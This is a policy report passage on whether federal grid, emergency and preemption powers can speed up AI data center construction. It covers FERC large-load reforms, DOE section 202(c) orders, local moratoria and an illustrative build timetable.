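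SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves the issue largely to the states. A developer in PJM may therefore face different terms in Ohio, Virginia and Pennsylvania. RTO Insider reported that FERC also denied a complaint by PJM's independent market monitor, which wanted PJM to have the authority to turn away large loads. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, shared the monitor's worries about prices and reliability but opposed "rationing" connections and wanted power plants built faster.

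### The November filings

FERC had said operators could ask for up to 90 more days to respond to the June orders. PJM asked for the extension to consult its members and develop new services for flexible customers, according to an August order (FERC, 2026). Grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, almost exactly when the longest possible extension ran out. Patel (2026) reported in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five of the six submitted sweeping changes to their tariffs.

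PJM proposed studying large loads and power plants together in a one-year review. Other proposals focused on flexible customers, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information on costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

PJM's year-long group study would take at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for studying a large load. It could still be faster for a developer who is also building a power plant, since one review would cover both projects and might avoid some upgrades. For a data center that needs only a modest connection, it could be slower than a good local utility is today. To avoid this, FERC might keep a separate 90-day route for simple requests.

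FERC normally has 60 days to act on a proposed tariff change, but it can ask for more information and restart the 60-day period. If it approved PJM's plan in January 2027 and the first review began soon afterward, developers would get their results in early 2028. Utilities would then have to build any lines and substations required by the review.

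## Can emergency orders find the electricity?

In a shortage, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets DOE keep existing power plants running and make large customers switch to their own generators. Since May 2025 DOE has issued orders under this section to stop seven old plants from closing. Together they can produce a little under 5 gigawatts, about a tenth of the demand DOE expects data centers to add by 2030. A federal appeals court ruled the first of these orders unlawful in September 2026, but DOE has kept all seven plants open.

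### What DOE can order

DOE can use section 202(c) during a war or when it finds an emergency exists. The causes named in the statute include a sudden rise in demand and shortages of electricity, power plants, transmission lines, fuel or water. DOE can order whatever temporary connections, generation and deliveries of electricity it thinks will best meet the emergency. Grid operators and utilities usually request these orders, but DOE can also act without a request.

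A power plant may have to exceed its pollution limits to obey. In 2015 Congress effectively waived federal, state and local environmental rules in that situation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), but it set conditions:

- The order can last up to 90 days. DOE can renew it for as long as it considers a renewal necessary to meet the emergency.
- The order may apply only in the hours when the emergency requires it.
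- DOE must limit the harm to the environment as far as practicable.

An order that doesn't conflict with environmental rules has no 90-day limit, but it must still be temporary. These conditions make section 202(c) a poor fit for a company like xAI, which wants to run gas turbines for its data center all year.

From 2000 to 2024, DOE's only orders for "temporary connections" linked the main Texas grid with neighboring ones. The term might also seem to cover connecting a new data center, but adding a 500-megawatt customer during a shortage would make the shortage worse, so DOE would struggle to show that it was meeting the emergency. An order also can't supply a missing line or transformer.

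### From storms to plant closures

By one count, the government used this power 29 times before 2000, including 22 times in connection with the Second World War. From 2000 to 2024, DOE used it for 16 events, mostly hurricanes, heat waves and winter storms. Between May 2025 and October 1, 2026, DOE used it for 23 more.

Orders for bad weather are usually short. In September 2023 DOE let 17 generating units in Texas exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days. The longest series of orders that the Congressional Research Service found ran from June 2017 to March 2019. It kept two coal units in Virginia available while a transmission facility was being built, so the need for the orders had a clear end. Under DOE's 1981 regulations, utilities can rely on an order in an unexpected shortage but must solve long-term problems themselves.

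In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14262, which directed DOE to identify the power plants most critical to reliability and keep them on the grid, using section 202(c) among other powers. The next month DOE ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two gas- and oil-fired units at Eddystone, Pennsylvania, to stay open just before their owners planned to close them. It did the same for four coal plants in December 2025 and another in Florida in June 2026. Grid operators do not appear to have requested any of these orders, though PJM publicly supported the one for Eddystone.

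Ordering a plant to stay open does not guarantee that it will work. On December 30, 2025, DOE ordered a coal unit at Craig, Colorado, to stay open, but a failed valve had already put the unit out of action for 11 days. It did not return to service until January 20, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026). Two of the unit's owners asked DOE to reconsider the order.

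### The fight over the Campbell plant

Campbell can produce 1,560 megawatts. Its owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant 15 years before the end of its design life, on May 31, 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026). MISO, the regional grid operator, found no reliability problem and approved the closure in 2022.

DOE issued its first order for Campbell eight days before the plant's closing date and has renewed it six times. The latest renewal runs until February 12, 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). By then the plant will have spent about 21 months under emergency orders, as long as the Virginia units did.

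DOE argues that the Midwest is losing plants that can run on demand while data centers, electric vehicles and factories need more electricity. MISO issued alerts on more than half the days in a ten-week stretch that began in June 2025, according to POWER. A survey of MISO's region forecast a shortfall of 1.4 gigawatts in 2027, growing to 8.2 gigawatts by 2030. DOE adds that replacing coal with wind and solar power makes the supply depend more on the weather.

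Michigan says there was no emergency. Its Attorney General told DOE in a filing that four years of planning would leave Consumers with more generating capacity than before, at a lower cost. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* reports that other opponents cited grid operators' data suggesting the affected regions had enough capacity until at least May 2027. They also said the closure plans relied on extra oil and gas generation, before counting new solar panels and batteries.

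Both sides could be right about the numbers. Campbell is about the right size to fill a 1.4-gigawatt gap in 2027, which is a reasonable argument for keeping it open a while longer. But if the gap was due in 2027, the region still had about two years to prepare when DOE declared an emergency in May 2025. The summer's alerts don't settle the question, because DOE was already keeping Campbell available and nobody can know how the grid would have performed without it.

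Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on May 15, 2026. They pressed both sides on the meaning of "emergency" and seemed less concerned with the evidence about Campbell, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*. The government argued that it should not have to wait for blackouts, when it would be too late to use the plant. Michigan and its allies argued that an emergency must be sudden, unexpected and imminent, and that other regulators are responsible for long-range planning.

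On September 11 the court ruled against DOE in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that section 202(c) applies when a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity calls for immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states." She gave three main reasons:

- The statute's wording describes a substantial shortfall that needs an immediate response.
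- The two subsections before it let utilities coordinate their supplies voluntarily and let states or utilities ask FERC to order connections and sales. Congress therefore seems to have meant DOE's emergency power as a last resort.
- For almost a century, states have decided which power plants to build and which to close.

The court said DOE's broader reading "invites frequent federal interventions" that threaten the stability of the energy market (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

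The ruling directly concerned only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier. DOE renewed its order for a coal plant at Centralia, Washington, on the day of the ruling, and by November 30 it had renewed the orders for the other six plants. The Associated Press described the seventh Campbell order as defying the court (Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). The judges had not ruled on that order, but DOE justified it as needed to prevent blackouts, a reason much like the one they had already rejected.

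DOE asked the full court to rehear the case. A group of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the judges had limited DOE's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, December 8, 2026) reports that the court has since denied the request. DOE can still appeal to the Supreme Court.

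The D.C. Circuit had paused challenges to other plants' orders until it decided the Campbell case, and it will probably now apply the same test to them. Washington State is challenging the Centralia order in the Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, which does not have to follow the Campbell ruling. The Centralia order expires on December 11, so DOE will soon have to decide whether to continue. A Senate bill, S. 4337, would let DOE delay a closure only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency.

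Orders for storms and heat waves are much safer legally because they respond to an immediate danger and grid operators usually request them. But even a legally doubtful order can keep a plant running for a long time. Campbell had already run for 15 months past its closing date when the court ruled.

### Who pays for Campbell

DOE does not pay to keep these plants open. Their owners sell electricity on the market and can ask FERC to let them recover the remaining costs from customers. In August 2025, FERC's *Order on Complaint* (2025) approved a method for dividing Campbell's costs that spreads them across MISO's Midwest region, which covers 11 states, according to RTO Insider's *EL25-90*. Customers in Illinois and Minnesota are therefore helping to pay for orders that their states challenged in court.

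The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that also sued, says the orders cost more than $600,000 a day, a figure it attributes to Consumers. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that by November 2026 the company said it had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. That averages at least $550,000 a day over the first six orders.

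The two daily figures are fairly close, although they may not both subtract the plant's income from selling electricity. In January 2026 Consumers Energy (2026) asked FERC to approve the costs of the first order after subtracting that income. FERC was still considering cost recovery when the court ruled, so it is unclear whether customers must pay for an order that DOE had no power to issue. The Sierra Club puts the cost to customers at more than $600 million for all the plants under these orders, with over half of it for Campbell.

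### Orders that send data centers to backup power

DOE can also use section 202(c) to take data centers off grid power during a shortage. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators he would let them call on customers' backup generators if the grid ran short of other supplies. DOE has since issued 17 orders of this kind, counting extensions, nine of them for PJM.

The latest order ran from October 13 to October 16, 2026, and attracted attention because it could affect data centers (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026). PJM had asked for help because it expected high demand while many power plants and transmission lines were out of service for maintenance. The order let PJM require backup generators to run as a last resort before or during the most serious level of energy alert, when it may have to cut off customers (Department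 of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions*, 2026).

The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), issued in July, covers generators and batteries at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. It exempts backup equipment that serves critical needs, including equipment at hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants and defense facilities. PJM must tell DOE within a day which generators it has used, and the owners can try to recover their costs through electricity rates.

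An AI company with a Pentagon contract might claim the defense exemption. Its case would be weak if the military used only part of a commercial campus, because the order refers to backup generators "at" defense facilities.

A data center with enough backup power can keep computing during one of these orders. The July order does not direct PJM to disconnect a data center without generators, but that data center could still lose power if PJM had to cut off customers. An emergency order is worse for a developer than agreeing to occasional cuts in return for an earlier grid connection, because the order offers only a chance to recover costs.

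It is unclear how much backup power grid operators have used. PJM came close to needing it on the evening of July 2. DOE estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, about seven times the capacity of the plants the department has kept open. Even a fraction of that backup generation could help the grid through a hot evening. But many backup generators are diesel engines with limited fuel on site, so they are a poor source of electricity for the rest of the year.

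### How much electricity the orders have kept

POWER published capacities for six of the seven plants in April 2026, before the Stanton order, so the figure for Stanton is approximate.

| Plant | Fuel | Capacity | Current order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | Coal | 1,560 megawatts | February 12, 2027 |
| Schahfer, Indiana | Coal | 847 megawatts | December 18, 2026 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | 760 megawatts | February 18, 2027 |
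| Centralia, Washington | Coal | 730 megawatts | December 11, 2026 |
| Stanton, Florida | Coal | about 450 megawatts | February 28, 2027 |
| Craig, Colorado | Coal | 446 megawatts | December 25, 2026 |
| Culley, Indiana | Coal | 103 megawatts | December 18, 2026 |
| Total | | about 4,900 megawatts | |

DOE forecast in July 2025 that data centers would add 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030. All seven plants running at full power would cover about a tenth of that. The campus planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, would use twice as much electricity as the seven plants can produce. Only Eddystone is in PJM, where it could supply about 2.5% of the 30 gigawatts of demand that PJM expected data centers to add between 2024 and 2030.

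People often cite the same DOE forecast to argue for keeping old plants open. In its low-supply scenario, electricity would fall short of demand for 817 hours in 2030, compared with about 8 hours a year now. But DOE explained that grid operators would not let demand grow that far, and that the hours represent "unrealizable AI and data center load growth." If there are too few power plants in 2030, new data centers may have to wait while existing customers keep their electricity.

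Keeping an old plant open for two or three years could still be worthwhile if a replacement is on the way, as in Virginia. But section 202(c) does not let DOE build the replacement. A developer can't plan a campus around an order that may end in 90 days, and the plant's owner has little reason to pay for major repairs.

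## Can states, counties and residents stop a project that Washington wants?

States, counties and residents can usually stop a project on private land. No federal statute overrides county zoning for data centers, and a president can't override it with an executive order alone. The federal government is in a stronger position on its own land, and its position is strongest when it owns and runs the data center itself, because then it doesn't need a county's approval. But Congress would have to fund such a facility, and the AI campuses now planned on federal land are private.

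### What Americans think of data centers

The Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 US adults in January 2026 (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*). A quarter had heard nothing about data centers. Among the rest, more people saw harm than good for the environment and household bills, while the opposite was true for jobs and tax revenue.

| Effect of data centers on | Mostly bad | Mostly good |
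|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% |

People who had heard a lot about data centers were more hostile to them. Of these, 67% thought data centers were mostly bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. People who live near a disputed project have more reason to follow the news, so this doesn't prove that information turns people against data centers. Democrats were more negative than Republicans, but few people in either party saw any benefit for the environment, bills or quality of life.

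Pew asked about the effects of data centers but not whether to restrict their construction. Verasight's *More Americans want to limit AI data centers than welcome them* (2026) found that 53% of the 1,000 people surveyed in March said the country should limit AI data centers, and 25% said it should welcome them. Opposition seems to have grown since. By September, repeated surveys showed large majorities against data centers in their own communities, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. The magazine also reported that more people would rather live next to a steel mill than a data center.

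### Counts of blocked projects and local bans

Estimates of the damage to developers vary widely because researchers count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. The research service Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations, as described in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gives a larger count of local laws than the National League of Cities' count from August 2026.

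| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | 45, worth $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2024 | Projects canceled | 6 |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Projects canceled | 25, needing 4.7 gigawatts |
| National League of Cities | August 2026 | Cities and counties with moratoria | at least 81 |
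| The Information | Mid-2026 | Bans and moratoria | more than 300 |

The dollar figures overstate how much construction has been lost, because they count a project that starts a few months late the same as one that never starts. Opposition is also rarely the only cause. Data Center Watch warned in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape" that includes utilities, regulation and the market.

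Cancellations are a better measure of lost capacity, and they look modest so far. The 4.7 gigawatts canceled in 2025 equal about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects US data centers to need in 2035. But the number of cancellations quadrupled from 2024 to 2025.

The number of organized groups opposing data centers more than doubled in early 2026, from 396 to 833, Fortune (2026) reported. It then leveled off, reaching only 843 by the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). There may be few places left for new groups to form, because existing ones already cover every state except Hawaii.

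The two counts of local laws differ by too much for timing to explain. The larger count includes bans as well as moratoria, and it may include proposals. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most of the local measures are pauses while officials write development standards, and that most states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction.

### New York, Oregon and other states

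On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on permitting large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state's environmental agency from processing permits that involve official discretion for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). A project can continue if the agency had marked its application complete by July 14 or if it needs only local permits. The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. It is therefore narrower than the Associated Press reported in ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), which said no large data centers could be built in the state for up to a year.

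Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order has no deadline and ends when another state agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and neighboring communities. By February 12, 2027, that agency must also publish a proposal on connecting large customers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The firm says it is unsettled whether a governor can suspend permits this way and whether developers who have already invested heavily have a right to continue. State legislators have passed a stricter bill that starts at 20 megawatts, but Hochul had not signed it when Foley & Lardner wrote. If she signs it, the bill could still apply to a developer who shrinks a project to 49 megawatts.

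Trump called New York's pause a "terrible decision" and demanded that the state reverse it immediately. Hochul refused within hours (Stan (2026), in *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*).

Oregon Governor Tina Kotek also asked her state's environmental regulator to pause permits, after an earlier ban on projects involving state land (DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). To defend data centers, five of the six members of Umatilla's city council voted in October to declare a state of emergency over the "threat of widespread financial loss" from the pause, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Oregon law lets cities declare an emergency over financial loss.

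Umatilla has more than 20 data center projects running or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. Its resolution asks Kotek to reconsider and authorizes the city manager to go to court. City staff admitted that budget reserves were healthy, so "emergency" may overstate the situation, but they feared the pause would make it harder to borrow for a new police station. The dispute shows that a statewide pause can also override local wishes.

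The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* notes that Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the state came within one House vote of a ban. Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states in the first quarter.

Maryland chose to regulate data centers rather than freeze them. In September, Governor Wes Moore signed an order creating a standard review process, a task force and a public dashboard, according to CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*. A standard process could even help developers by making decisions more predictable.

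In Tennessee, the two counties that contain Oak Ridge, Anderson and Roane, adopted two-year moratoria. Pounds reported that neither applies inside the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning. DOE has turned down data center proposals for its land there but did not cite local opposition as a reason. The moratoria probably matter more to a developer considering private land nearby than to one considering the federal site.

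### Residents' objections and the replies

Residents' main complaints include higher electricity bills. Fortune quoted a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, as saying of the cost of new infrastructure, "It doesn't go to the developer." Residents also object to noise, air pollution, water use and the loss of land to buildings, substations and power lines. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that they also doubt developers' economic promises.

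Distrust of AI probably explains part of the opposition. A steel mill is usually dirtier and noisier than a data center, so nuisance alone can't easily explain why people would prefer to live near the mill. Much of the anger also comes from outside the affected towns. A petition against one Tennessee project gathered more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, far more than the population of a typical county.

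The administration has responded mainly with economic arguments. Trump has urged communities to accept data centers for their jobs and tax revenue, according to *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (St. George, 2026). On August 31 he wrote that places that refuse them will "end up being backwards and poor." Umatilla's budget fears suggest that the tax revenue can be substantial, though a county that grants large tax breaks to attract a campus will get less of it.

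Trump has promoted a Ratepayer Protection Pledge to keep data centers' costs off household electricity bills. The White House expected to announce in July that 23 governors had signed (Rowe (2026), in *WATCH LIVE*). The pledge is voluntary, so residents worried about rates have more reason to trust binding state laws. California, Ohio and Utah have enacted laws that go further than the pledge, according to the state policy firm MultiState.

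Developers say newer cooling systems use much less water. Critics reply that a large AI campus can strain a local supply even with an efficient system. Both claims can be true, since a campus that uses little water per megawatt can still use a lot in total when it draws a gigawatt.

Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that banning a data center doesn't reduce demand for computing and only sends the facility and its tax revenue elsewhere. That is a good argument for a county that wants the revenue, but it is less persuasive for residents who mainly want the campus built somewhere else. It also weakens the case for a federal override, because a project that can move doesn't need Washington to overrule the ban.

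Some developers have gone to court, and TechRadar reports early victories. These cases generally concern whether a local government followed state law, so a developer can win without federal help.

### Does federal law override local zoning?

Federal law preempts state and local law when Congress says so in a statute or regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. It also preempts a state or local law that makes it impossible to obey a federal law or that obstructs the federal law's purpose.

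No federal statute now expressly overrides zoning for data centers. According to MultiState, Trump's executive orders on data centers speed up federal permits but do not change state authority over land use and utilities. His plan to override state AI laws exempts data center infrastructure and permitting, according to 930 AM The Answer's *Texas Republicans at odds with Trump AI expansion goals into rural areas*.

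A general federal policy in favor of AI would probably not be enough either. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear power plants, although Congress had long promoted nuclear power. Congress had taken over regulating nuclear safety, but California said its reasons were economic. In 2019 the Court also let Virginia keep its ban on uranium mining. A state that can refuse a federally licensed reactor because of its cost should also be able to refuse a data center because of its effect on electricity bills.

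Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that Trump already has the legal tools to override state moratoria and should use them quickly. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell expects data centers to go ahead whatever communities do, because they are "too important" to stop (Bracewell, 2026). The most plausible existing tool is the Defense Production Act. In August, a federal judge held that the Act could override state law for a California pipeline. California has appealed, and a data center would be a harder case.

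The Clean Air Act puts some pressure on states that freeze air permits. A state must decide on a completed application for a major new source of pollution within a year, and the developer can sue if it doesn't. New York avoids much of this problem for now because its pause mainly affects applications that were still incomplete. A county that refuses to rezone farmland faces no such deadline.

Developers can challenge state laws on other grounds. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* predicts claims that special electricity rates for data centers violate equal protection or the Federal Power Act, and that some state laws burden interstate commerce. A moratorium that treats local and out-of-state developers alike would be hard to defeat on interstate commerce grounds.

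### What Congress could change

Congress could almost certainly limit local bans, because data centers serve customers across state lines. Reason cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. Under that law, local governments still decide where cell towers go, but they can't ban wireless service or reject a tower over radio emissions that meet federal limits. They must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons for a refusal. A similar law for data centers could end open-ended moratoria and still let counties set noise limits and distances from homes.

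Bracewell also mentions gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents. Pipelines are the more encouraging precedent for developers because FERC's approval of an interstate pipeline largely overrides local objections. An override can also work slowly, as it has for power lines. In 2005 Congress let FERC approve certain lines that states had held up, but a federal appeals court narrowed that power in 2009, and Congress had to revise it in 2021.

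It is less clear how far Congress could go beyond siting. *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that, according to analysts, nobody has tested whether the federal government can claim unlimited authority to regulate data centers.

The rule against commandeering state and local officials binds Congress as well as the president. The Supreme Court established the rule in 1992, when it struck down part of a law that pushed states to take ownership of radioactive waste. Congress could therefore forbid a county to enforce a ban on data centers, but it could not order the county's staff to review the plans and inspect the wiring. If Congress removed the need for local permits, a federal agency might have to do that work.

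Congress can also offer states money on the condition that they cooperate, as long as the condition is clear and not coercive. A president has a much weaker legal basis for adding conditions that Congress did not authorize.

### Taking the land

The federal government can take private land for public use without the state's consent, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1875. Under a 1931 law, the government can become the owner on the day it files the required papers in court and deposits its estimate of the land's value. The former owner can argue about the price while construction goes ahead.

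But as with a power plant, the agency needs a law that lets it acquire the property. Congress has let private companies with federal pipeline approvals take land, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that this includes state-owned land. No statute gives data center developers a similar right. In 2006 President George W. Bush told agencies not to take property merely to benefit private parties, although a president can revoke that order.

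Taking land does not by itself solve a zoning problem. When a county rejects a project, the developer often already owns the site or has an option on it. If the federal government took the site and leased it back, the developer would be a private tenant on federal land, and its exemption from local rules could still be disputed. Taking land would help more when a landowner refuses to sell a strip needed for a power line.

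### Private and federal operators compared

State and local governments have very different powers over a data center depending on who owns the land and who runs the facility.

| | Private campus on private land | Private tenant on federal land | Facility the government owns and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| County zoning and moratoria | Apply | Depends on the land's legal status and the federal program | Do not apply |
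| State air and water permits | Apply | Generally apply | Apply, but the president can grant some exemptions |
| Property tax | Owner pays, unless exempt | State can often tax the tenant's interest | None |
| State rules on buying electricity | Apply | Generally apply | Mostly apply |
| Who pays for construction | Investors | Investors | Congress |

A county can refuse to rezone private land for a private campus, and a state can refuse a permit, even if the White House supports the project. The developer's main protection is state law, which may limit the reasons for a refusal or require compensation in extreme cases.

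Whether state and local laws apply to a private tenant on federal land depends partly on whether the state gave up its authority over that land. At some military bases, the state did so long ago. State laws passed since then generally don't apply there, even to private companies, so a county moratorium from 2026 would have no effect. On most public land in the West, the state kept its authority, and its laws apply unless they conflict with federal law.

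In 1987, the Supreme Court considered whether California could require a state permit from a company that mined limestone in a national forest. The Court assumed that the state could not decide how federal land should be used, but it held that the state could still set environmental conditions. By that reasoning, a county probably couldn't ban a data center that a federal statute allowed on its site, but the state could limit the data center's noise, emissions and water use. If a state set conditions so strict that they worked as a ban, a court would have to decide whether they still counted as regulation.

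The federal government's own facilities have much stronger protection, because states cannot regulate them directly unless Congress has clearly agreed. Two of the leading cases involve uranium plants where DOE now wants private data centers. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not make federal facilities, including the Paducah plant, obtain state air permits. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), which arose at the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, the Court confirmed that a federal facility keeps its protection even when a private contractor operates it.

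The federal government could therefore own an AI data center, hire a company to run it and ignore a county moratorium. Federal law tells agencies to consider local zoning when they build, but does not let a county sue to enforce those rules. Government control thus provides a legal power that encouraging private builders cannot.

The immunity has limits, however. Congress responded to *Hancock* by requiring federal facilities to obtain state air permits. The president can exempt a federal facility from many air rules for a year at a time if the country's paramount interest requires it, but not from the federal emission standards for new equipment such as gas turbines. Federal agencies must also generally follow state utility law when they buy electricity, so federal ownership would do little to shorten the wait for a grid connection.

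A state or city can also refuse to help. In 2014 a Utah legislator who objected to government surveillance proposed cutting off local support, including water, for a National Security Agency data center near Salt Lake City, but the bill failed. The rule against commandeering would protect a simple refusal to cooperate, but states may not discriminate against the federal government, so a law aimed only at federal data centers would be vulnerable in court.

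Cost is the biggest obstacle to federal ownership. At the roughly $55 million per megawatt planned for Paducah, a one-gigawatt federal campus would cost about $55 billion, far more than the $1 billion Congress set aside for the Defense Production Act in 2025. A smaller facility for military or intelligence work is much more realistic.

A developer might offer to pay for the building and transfer ownership to the government while keeping most of the computing power for commercial customers. That could be cheaper for taxpayers, but it would invite a lawsuit over whether the campus was really a federal facility. In a 1982 tax case, the Supreme Court held that private contractors at federal sites did not share the government's immunity from state taxes merely because they worked for it. A court might be similarly skeptical of a campus that the government owned but commercial customers mostly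 used.

### The political cost of an override

Several Republicans in Congress want to protect local control, although the president, also a Republican, strongly supports data centers. Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced a bill in August 2026 that would bar federal agencies from displacing state or local control over data centers (U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act*). It covers only non-federal land, so it would not stop the government from leasing or building on its own property. The bill had not moved past a House committee, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10119* (2026).

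Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, another Republican, proposed limiting developers' ability to sue towns that reject them. His bill would also deny federal tax incentives to developers who don't sign a binding agreement on community benefits (Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026)). The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* calls for a law stating that presidents cannot use emergency powers to displace local zoning for data centers.

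Supporters of data centers disagree about whether states can solve the problem themselves. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner presents South Dakota as a model. The state rejected a moratorium, required large facilities to cover their own costs and let local governments regulate or block projects. The cost requirement addresses the complaint about utility bills, but a county that doesn't want a data center can still refuse one.

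West Virginia took the opposite approach and barred counties from limiting data centers. Other states have told local governments to decide on permits faster or limited their reasons for refusing them, according to The Regulatory Review. State legislators can make these changes without raising the constitutional problems of a federal override, because counties and cities get their powers from the state.

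Reason magazine doubts that many more states will follow. States have overridden local zoning to get more housing built, but governors and counties are often restricting data centers together. It calls federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, the industry's best hope, and says data centers still have some support among federal policymakers because of national security concerns about the AI race. Reason may be right about the direction of state politics, but a developer needs only one willing state with enough electricity, and places like Umatilla are asking for more data centers.

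An override would also give residents who had objected to noise or water use a new complaint, that Washington had taken away their vote. A hostile state would still control many of the permits and utility decisions that the project needed. A developer who pays for grid upgrades and reaches an agreement with the county might lose some money but face less risk of local lawsuits.

Many local moratoria may also expire before a court can rule on an override. Those around Oak Ridge last two years. The lawsuit by 15 states against Trump's energy emergency had gone 17 months without a decision on whether it could proceed, and an appeal could add another year or more.

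## How much construction time could these powers save?

Faster permits, priority for equipment and a quicker grid connection could together halve the time it takes to open a large AI data center, from about five and a half years to under three. That estimate is optimistic, and each measure would save much less by itself. Without emergency powers, xAI brought almost a gigawatt of computing online in under 16 months by generating its own electricity.

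### An illustrative timetable

Suppose a developer spends 12 months getting permits. Three tasks then run side by side. Connecting to the grid takes 48 months, waiting for transformers and other equipment takes 30, and constructing the buildings takes 20. Commissioning (testing everything and switching it on) then adds 6 months. The campus opens after 66 months (12 + 48 + 6), because the grid connection is the slowest of the three tasks.

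These durations are illustrative, but they fit published figures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge* gives four to five years for a grid connection and 18 to 24 months for construction. Air permits for on-site power can take a year or more even in Texas, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The 30 months for equipment matches Wood Mackenzie's average wait of 128 weeks for a power transformer.

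| Change | Permits | Grid connection | Equipment | Building | Commissioning | Total | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 48 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 66 | |
| Faster permits | 3 | 48 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 57 | 9 |
| Faster equipment | 12 | 48 | 12 | 20 | 6 | 66 | 0 |
| Faster grid connection | 12 | 24 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 48 | 18 |
| All three | 3 | 24 | 12 | 20 | 6 | 33 | 33 |

Faster equipment delivery saves no time by itself, because the transformers would sit in storage until the grid connection was ready. But once the connection takes only 24 months, the 30-month wait for equipment determines the opening date, and shortening it saves another 6 months. The three measures together therefore save 33 months, although their separate savings add up to only 27.

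The results depend heavily on the wait for the grid. RaboResearch's *The sprint* (2026), from the research arm of the Dutch bank Rabobank, puts this wait at 36 to 84 months. The next table halves the grid wait and keeps the other durations the same.

| Grid wait | Total before any change | Saved by halving the grid wait | Saved by all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 54 months | 6 months | 25 months |
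| 48 months | 66 months | 18 months | 33 months |
| 84 months | 102 months | 42 months | 51 months |

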